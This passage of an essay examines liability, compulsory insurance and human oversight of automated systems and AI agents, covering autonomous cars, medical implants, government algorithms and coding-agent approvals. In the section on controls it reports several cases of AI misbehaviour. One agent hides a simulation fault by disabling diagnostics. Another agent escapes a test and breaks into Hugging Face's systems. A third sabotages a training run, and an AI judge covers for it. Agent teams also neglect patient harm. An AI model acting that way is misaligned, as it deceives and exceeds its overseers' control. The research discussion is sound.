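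A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause also has more reason to adopt a risky technology. An electricity company might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose. Such a company has little reason to insure voluntarily, since most of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calculates how a legal requirement to insure changes the expected cost of a risky activity. Someone with $100,000 in assets who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000 if uninsured. A compulsory policy for $500,000 costs $5,000, which makes the activity less attractive. Compulsory insurance therefore discourages people who were counting on not having to pay, although voluntary insurance can encourage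 a firm that fears a large loss to adopt automation.

The effect of compulsory insurance on care again depends on what the insurer can observe. If premiums reflect care, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $500 to this person with the policy and $100 without it. If premiums do not reflect care, compulsory insurance leads the person to take less care, and under full cover they take none. Paying the premium also weakens the incentive to take care, since someone who has spent $10,000 of their $100,000 on insurance has only $90,000 left to lose.

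Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets, which does not weaken the incentives of those who qualify. But this excludes some poorer people whose activity would do more good than harm, as an insurance requirement can if they cannot afford the premium. Shavell would therefore set the asset minimum below the full harm. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked his model for cases where care reduces the size of the harm rather than its probability, and found that it might then be best to exclude everyone who could not pay in full.

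### When the harm is larger than any firm can pay

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A company worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is only $20,000 a year. Compulsory cover of $1 billion adds a premium of about $100,000, which brings the total to about 12 per cent of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance therefore only partly corrects the incentive to adopt risky automation. The company still has a reason to prevent such an accident, because the policy would leave $9 billion unpaid and the company would lose everything it owns. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, the company has less reason to prevent accidents small enough for the policy to cover in full.

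A requirement to insure may be impossible to meet if the technology is new. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, examined European proposals to make operators of high-risk AI systems insure themselves. Insurers had few records of past losses for calculating premiums, and the law on liability was unsettled. Faure and Li would make financial security compulsory only where an activity could cause serious damage and bankrupt the person responsible.

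They also object to accepting insurance as the only form of security. Shipowners share liabilities through mutual associations, and many hospitals share malpractice losses among themselves. Members of such groups may be able to monitor one another better than an outside insurer could. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid from its own resources, but self-insurance works only for firms with enough money. If no insurer sells the required policy, requiring it effectively bans the activity.

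### When the harm is hard to trace or slow to appear

If the firm can pay but victims identify it as the cause only a quarter of the time, the $1,000 precaution saves the firm only $750, so the firm does not take it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe how AI agents could make this common. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool.

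Compulsory insurance does not fix this. The premium reflects the claims an insurer expects to pay, so full cover would cost at most $2,500 even though the expected harm is $10,000. A firm that can pay and dislikes risk would probably buy the policy anyway. If the insurer cannot observe care, forcing a firm to take full cover removes even the $750 incentive.

Courts could in theory quadruple the damages to make up for the cases that victims miss. That restores the incentive if the firm can pay $400,000, but a firm that can't is judgment-proof. Mukherjee and Chang want to raise the chance of finding the responsible person by having courts map how people and AI systems interacted, and use an agent's goals, predictions and safety design as evidence of human fault.

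A long delay does not weaken deterrence if the firm survives and owes interest on the damages, but the firm may close first. If it has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, the chance that it will still exist in 30 years is about 21 per cent. A precaution that would prevent $3,000 of expected harm, in today's money, then saves the firm only about $640 in expected damages. Managers who expect to have left by then may give the harm even less weight.

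Compulsory insurance can help when harm appears decades later, because the firm pays the premium now. This works only if the policy covers the late harm and the insurer can estimate that harm and remain solvent. If the policy covers only claims made during the current year, the premium will leave out most of the late harm. The firm may also take less care if the insurer cannot observe its precautions, as happens with immediate harm too.

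### Whether personal accountability makes people check the machine

Liability usually falls on a firm, while the person watching the machine may have little personal stake in an error. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick began to test whether holding that person accountable would reduce automation bias. They distinguished omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which someone follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

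Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people and reported a benefit for those who saw themselves as accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, then tested professional pilots on simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this does not show that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often.

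In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a clearer result from a laboratory experiment. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Because the experimenters imposed the accountability, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison among pilots. The results may differ because pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

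These experiments suggest that accountability can make people check automated advice more, at least when they do not already feel responsible. But the participants could compare the advice with other instruments. An employee who approves an AI agent's summary of 300 documents may be able to check it only by reading them. Holding that employee responsible without allowing time to read the documents may only provide someone to blame, as Elish warned.

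### Turning liability into controls

A human operator who hides a fault may lose a job or a professional reputation. An AI agent has neither, so liability can affect its choices only through the people who deploy it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent sent to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could finish the job by loosening an accuracy setting or switching off a diagnostic, which would hide the fault. Making the laboratory pay later would not stop the agent from doing this. DeBardeleben argues that liability must therefore lead to controls that apply before the agent acts, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

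DeBardeleben recommends mostly ordinary engineering controls. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, test changes in a disposable copy of the system, and stop if its authority is unclear. A separate person or system should approve sensitive actions. He cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, had weakened its tendency to refuse them, and had relied on containment that failed, despite any liability the company expected to face.

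This argument is compatible with Shavell's theory, in which a firm that expects to pay damages spends money on care beforehand. According to DeBardeleben, a human employee's fear of the consequences provides some caution that the firm does not have to build. If a machine replaces the employee, the firm may need to spend more on controls to replace that caution and keep the risk the same.

Adding a second AI system as a reviewer may not be enough. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. The AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

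Built-in controls have one advantage over human watchfulness because, as Shavell noted in 1986, insurers can verify a safety device more easily than people's behavior. A limit on an agent's permissions, or a log of who approved what, is closer to a device. An insurer that inspected such records could charge less for better controls, but it could hardly charge less for more attentive employees.

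## The view that faster adoption is a benefit

When automation is safer than what it replaces, a licence effect prevents accidents by speeding up adoption. But a strictly liable maker pays for the accidents its machines cause and earns nothing for those they prevent, unless customers pay extra for safety. Supporters of faster adoption therefore see some liability as a needless barrier that clearer rules, guarantees or insurance could remove.

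### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, asked how safe automated cars should be before the public can buy them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes their computer model. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly they will switch to automated cars, how safe those cars are at first, how fast they improve and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. It does not predict whether the assumptions will come true.

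Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which describes two futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

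The early launch saves more people partly because each automated mile is slightly safer from the start. The software also learns from driving, so it improves sooner when more people use it. Much of the result follows from these assumptions, since delay has little benefit if the cars are safer than human drivers when they go on sale and only improve afterwards.

Even so, Kalra and Groves did not recommend a launch at 10 per cent. Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. The report suggests that a "middle ground" may save the most lives (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, 2017). RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and says this did not influence the work.

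### What critics of early launch dispute

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that nobody can tell early on whether a car is 10 per cent safer than a human driver. American roads have about one death per 74 million miles, and robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles at the time. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would have a 92 per cent chance of covering 3 million miles without killing anyone. A company would need about 220 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were safer.

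Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026) write in *Building Trust Through Transparency* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a far wider margin than 10 per cent. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an article by a neurosurgeon who compares the case for robotaxis to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Schneier remarks that the article sounds as if Waymo had paid for it.

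The comparison with a trial is also imperfect because doctors assign patients at random, whereas a robotaxi company chooses where to drive. Koopman and Widen note that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A fair comparison must therefore match the roads, weather and age of the cars. Past mileage also may not reveal a danger that human drivers do not share, such as a faulty software update that affects every car in a fleet at once.

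Cheaper travel could cancel some of the gain. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that people may travel further in automated cars, so total deaths could rise even if each mile became moderately safer. By the same break-even rule as for tobacco, people who switch to cars that are 10 per cent safer would wipe out the benefit by travelling just 11 per cent further. The objection therefore matters most if the cars are launched at the lowest threshold.

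Koopman and Widen also care about who bears the risk. Total deaths could fall while pedestrian deaths rise, and a car launched too early could endanger today's road users for the benefit of later ones. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, add that talk of lives saved has crowded out other ways to make roads safer. Comparing an early launch with a late one cannot show whether the same effort would save more lives if it went into better roads or public transport.

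### Guarantees that inform buyers

People may not buy a safer car even when its maker is allowed to sell it. *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, in The MIT Press Reader, explains that most drivers think they are better than average, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver would attract few of them. Buyers may also doubt the maker's safety claims, and a guarantee can help reassure them.

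Suppose two makers each sell 10,000 automated cars that look equally safe to buyers. Over ten years, each of the safe maker's cars has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, and each of the dangerous maker's cars has a 10 per cent chance. An accident costs $20,000, so a promise to pay for accidents over the ten years costs the safe maker $200 per car and the dangerous maker $2,000.

If buyers pay $1,000 more for a guaranteed car, the safe maker gains $800 by offering the guarantee, while the dangerous maker would lose $1,000. So only the safe maker offers it, and buyers can tell the cars apart without testing them. Economists call such a promise a signal.

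The signal fails if the dangerous maker can profit by copying it. This can happen if buyers will pay more than $2,000 extra, or if the guarantee costs little to give. In the table, the extra price is fixed at $1,000.

| Guarantee | Cost per car to safe maker | Cost per car to dangerous maker | Dangerous maker's gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents for ten years | $200 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
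| First year only | $20 | $200 | $800 |
| Ten years, but each maker has only $5 million | $200 | $500 | $500 |
| Rare disasters only | $10 | $100 | $900 |

The one-year guarantee costs a tenth as much if accidents happen at a steady rate, and even less if faults appear with age. In the third case, the dangerous maker should expect 1,000 accidents costing $20 million, but it can lose only $5 million, or $500 per car. This assumes that the maker's owners have already withdrawn the extra money buyers paid.

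The last row assumes a failure that causes $1 billion of damage across the fleet, with a ten-year probability of 1 in 10,000 for the safe maker and 1 in 1,000 for the dangerous one. Covering this risk costs little on average, even for a dangerous maker that could pay in full. A maker with only $5 million would expect to pay at most 50 cents per car. A maker may also not know its own risk, because it has no past disasters to learn from.

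By this reasoning, BYD's promise to pay for parking damage could be informative, since minor parking accidents are common enough to make the promise expensive for a maker with a bad system. But buyers would learn little from it about the car's safety at high speed.

*Product safety, contracts, and liability* shows that a firm with certain kinds of customers does best by disclaiming liability in its contracts and spending too little on safety. In those cases the law has to make up for the missing guarantee.

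### Medical implants and their suppliers

When the maker of a faulty product cannot pay, injured people may sue its suppliers, as happened with Vitek, once the leading American producer of jaw-joint implants. Regulators approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons quickly took it up, but some years later they found that it could break apart and cause bone loss. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

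DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, including makers of products unrelated to the lawsuits, such as heart valves. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used this episode to measure how liability affects new technology. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subjects of the lawsuits, so that fears about those products would not distort the result.

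The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, each category of implant technology averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 Galasso and Luo would have expected, a 36 per cent fall. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of suppliers, rather than weaker demand for implants, caused much of the decline. Applications to market new high-risk implants fell by about half.

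Galasso and Luo estimate the lost benefits at $4.1 billion a year or more. They call the figure illustrative, and it does not fully account for the injuries that the devices that were never developed might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered over the next four to five years.

This is good evidence that liability can hold back useful technology. But it concerns suppliers that earned almost nothing from implants and did not control their design. The 1998 law helped these suppliers and left the manufacturers liable. Galasso and Luo think AI and robotics could face a similar problem if large firms supply many start-ups that might go bankrupt after an accident.

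Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, the firm was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to market a new device in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, and firms did not patent less. Devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

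Liability may even encourage invention, because firms can sell products that reduce their customers' risk of being sued. Galasso and Luo summarise their earlier finding that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability.

### How liability changes the launch date

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, modelled a company that decides how much to invest in the safety of an automated car, when to launch it and what to charge. The company is strictly liable for a fixed share of the damage from every accident. Its investment builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which loses 7 per cent of its value each year without further spending. The accident rate is:

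Accidents per car per year = 0.12 / (0.05 + S)

Conventional cars have 0.074 accidents per car per year, so the automated car matches that rate when S reaches about 1.57. Dawid and Muehlheusser based most of the other figures on the American car market in 2017.

If the company must pay more than 29 per cent of the damage, it never develops the car. Below that level, a larger share makes the car safer in the long run, because the company saves more from each accident it prevents. But a larger share also raises the price and reduces sales. Expecting fewer early sales, the company invests less at first and launches later. During the first eight years, the car is safest if the company pays nothing. The 29 per cent share takes 20 years to produce the safest car.

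The company invests in safety even when it pays for none of the losses, because buyers who bear them will pay less for a dangerous car. But the 29 per cent threshold should not guide policy, because Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of investment so that a threshold would exist.

They conclude that extra strict liability for makers of automated cars would do more harm than good, because the short-term costs outweigh the long-term gain in safety. But with their figures, the first automated cars have more accidents than conventional ones, and enthusiasts value them enough to buy them anyway. Lighter liability makes this dangerous period start sooner. The argument is therefore weaker than RAND's, in which the cars are safer from the first day, and it is open to Koopman and Widen's objection to endangering today's road users for the benefit of later ones.

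Dawid and Muehlheusser found that, in their model, a negligence rule encourages early investment without reducing safety in the long run. A minimum safety standard for launch has much the same effect, so the model does not support having no rules.

### The case for insuring AI agents

Several new companies make a similar argument about AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025, with $15 million from investors, to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues that once an AI company offers to do a customer's work, someone has to take responsibility for it. *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), the law firm Orrick's interview with Kvist, presents standards and insurance as a route to "faster, safer adoption".

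In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani say the insurance would come with technical standards and regular audits. If the audits measure the precautions that prevent losses, and premiums depend on the results, this could answer Shavell's concern about insurers that cannot observe care.

AIUC has a commercial interest in this argument, since it can sell more insurance and audits if more firms use agents. Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI agents. An insurer that pays claims itself also has a reason to reject dangerous customers, but only where its policies cover the harm they might cause. Trout, who argues for AI insurance on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, works for AIUC but completed the research before joining and without its funding. Trout names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch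 as other start-ups in the market.

The view also has support outside the industry. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the shortage of cover is unintentionally slowing American AI. It proposes licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would help insurers charge careful firms less. It also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. Free or underpriced federal cover could encourage wasteful adoption, as other free cover does.

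## The view that human oversight gives cover to faulty systems

Unlike an insurer, who pays something when a machine fails, a human overseer may only give the impression that somebody is checking. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that this often happens when laws require human oversight of government algorithms. He says the overseers cannot reliably catch errors, but their presence overcomes objections that might have kept a bad tool out of use.

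### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk-scoring tools. He defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

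Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's main data protection law does. Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make a federal agency's final decision when it is likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

Green then compares these demands with research on how people use algorithms. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people overrule the algorithm at the right times, and mostly they do not. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white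 defendants with the same score. Several policies rely on explanations of the algorithm to make oversight meaningful, but in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice.

He traces the difficulty to a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks them to find the algorithm's mistakes. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

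The next claim is that ineffective oversight makes faulty tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and due process, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, the court's worries remain.

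He adds that even perfect oversight would not justify some tools. If police surveillance is unjust when it works as intended, a reviewer who removes its errors only makes the surveillance harder to oppose. Because this objection is about rights, evidence about error rates cannot settle it.

Green shows how courts and agencies justify their tools, but not what they would have done without human oversight to cite. *Loomis* is his best evidence of a licence effect, because the court allowed the program on the condition that judges exercised their own discretion. But nobody knows whether the court would otherwise have banned it.

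Whether such a licence does net harm depends on what the algorithm replaces. Suppose caseworkers get 8 per cent of decisions wrong and a new tool gets 12 per cent wrong, and the agency adopts the tool only because a reviewer will check it. The reviewer must correct a third of the tool's errors to bring the rate back to 8 per cent. If the reviewer also overturns 2 per cent of the tool's correct decisions, that adds about 1.8 errors per 100 cases, and the reviewer must correct 48 per cent of the tool's errors to compensate. If the tool is more accurate than the caseworkers, people are better off even if the reviewer does nothing. Green cites evidence on both sides, including studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately than public servants.

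### His proposed remedy

Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be off limits. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is poor, humans alone would decide. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could do most of the work. In mixed cases, humans would decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

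If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also have to show that the oversight works. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and approve or reject the tool. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The process would put the burden of proof on the agency and make its leaders answer for the choice. It would also delay good tools along with bad ones, which would do harm if existing decisions are worse than those made with the good tools.

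### Who takes the blame

Elish's comparison of the operator to a car's crumple zone explains why an organisation might be content with weak oversight. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They lacked adequate training for this and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over in an emergency, so an operator who takes the blame may have had little chance of preventing the accident.

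Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

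In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many AI safety methods push responsibility onto front-line developers and users. They would rather have designers remove hazards from the whole system.

The accident histories show that blame shifts to operators, but not how many managers count on that shift when they decide to buy a system.

### Whether the chance to intervene increases use

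Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people are more likely to prefer an algorithm when they can correct it. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from a person who had done the task earlier. Sele and Chugunova selected human estimates that were almost identical to the model's. They told the students that the two sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Some students had to accept the estimate, while others could adjust it.

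Students who could not adjust the estimate chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. They changed the algorithm's estimates less than the human ones, although the two sets of estimates were nearly the same. Whatever the source, they were less likely to correct estimates with large errors, and tended to make smaller corrections when they did.

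Sele and Chugunova conclude that having a human in the loop increases the use of algorithms and reduces accuracy. However, in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, they describe the loss of accuracy with algorithmic advice as statistically insignificant. The pattern of corrections is more worrying, because the overseers corrected least in the cases where they could have helped most.

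The 7-point increase is also uncertain, and the headline figures alone do not establish it. If the students had split evenly between the two conditions and made one choice each, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 17.5. The students seem to have chosen several times, which narrows the range, but by less than independent choices would, because one person's choices tend to be similar. The increase would be distinguishable from zero only if all the choices together were worth at least about 660 independent ones.

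*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) provides stronger support. It is by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who built the statistical model that Sele and Chugunova used. People chose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own, and were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the rules allowed only small changes. In the Zurich experiment, students could adjust the human advice too, so the 7 points measure only how much adjustment added to the algorithm's appeal relative to a human adviser's. They may therefore understate how much a promise of control increases use.

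People settle for very little control over algorithms, which supports Green's suspicion that token oversight is enough to win acceptance. Dietvorst and his colleagues, though, saw giving them this control as a way to stop people rejecting algorithms that forecast better than they do.

### How users supervise AI agents

As users of AI agents gain experience, they grant the agents more autonomy and also interrupt them more often. The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked for permission by default before many actions. According to The Decoder's report on data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rise from about 5 to 9 per cent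 of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one instruction.

In a text republished by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually changing the default settings to suit themselves.

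The rise in interruptions may overstate how closely experienced users watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction from a novice leads to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions among new users to 0.75 among experienced ones. This is only an illustration, since expertise in that study means knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool.

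Having users approve each action is not necessarily safer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

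Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than most developers because they were not working on their own code, but this was true throughout each session, so it does not explain why they became less vigilant.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave their agents more freedom made up for it by checking risky actions more closely. Greater autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and did not go with more use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Of the developers surveyed, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those working on systems whose failure could cause physical,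 medical or operational harm reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though a survey cannot show what caused it.

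Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were no laxer about its actions than other developers, which counts against a licence effect. Among the careful reviewers, 61 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. If careful code review had made developers feel entitled to relax about actions, the careful reviewers should have been the laxer group. Their care with code simply did not carry over to commands, some of which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the code.

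Habitual approval causes further problems if a system treats it as consent. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), which drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Otherwise, a system could take a tired user's clicks as standing permission.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding overseers can also weaken oversight, because each may assume that another will act. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in AI by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

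In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built programs with a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other advanced models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. Tests of a model alone, or of a team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

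In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had found it. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the difference in safety. They explained less of the gap in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to identify the behaviours and told it beforehand how each run had turned out, which may have made the connection look stronger. They also tested only Anthropic's models.

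Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems across the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This suggests that a checker's responsibility and authority matter more than the number of checkers, which may also be true of human safety teams at AI companies.

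### When oversight catches errors

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence mostly shows bad oversight failing. Green mentions a better case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also notes that people can make better use of an algorithm if they record their own judgement before they see its advice.

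Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

Polish job centres failed on several of these between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could in principle change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

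The main problem in Australia's Robodebt scheme was the staff's incentives. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and demanded repayment where the two did not match. Employees could reject these demands, but managers rewarded them for the number they issued, and many employees sent demands out without proper review.

Overseers may lack good intentions even without such targets. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

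The Claude Code figures fit the condition about information. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of requests for individual actions. A plan sets out the whole approach before the work begins, whereas a request may be one of hundreds and show only a single command. Users may reject plans as much for taste as for errors. But Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspect the exact code changes an agent makes are less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

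EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time and training them on examples of the system's failures. Even experienced radiologists did worse when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions, so expertise alone is not enough. For critical decisions, a second person can judge the case without seeing the first person's answer. The reviewers in the agent teams, by contrast, checked work that someone else had already done.

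People who oversee a system that rarely fails also need practice at noticing failures. Some X-ray screening equipment inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who supervise automated decisions.

These measures suit a sound system that makes occasional mistakes. EDPS cites Green's paper and agrees that oversight cannot make up for a system being unreliable or violating people's rights, and that public review should come before deployment. Such a review could use planted errors to measure what share of mistakes the overseers catch. In the caseworker example, an agency could find out before launch whether its reviewers correct the necessary third of the tool's errors.

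## Driving: what guarantees and safety features do to behaviour

Driving offers better evidence than most fields on whether protection changes behaviour, because police and insurers have counted road accidents for decades and newer cars log much of what their drivers do. The most direct case comes from China, where BYD has promised to pay for accidents its software causes.

### BYD's promise to pay

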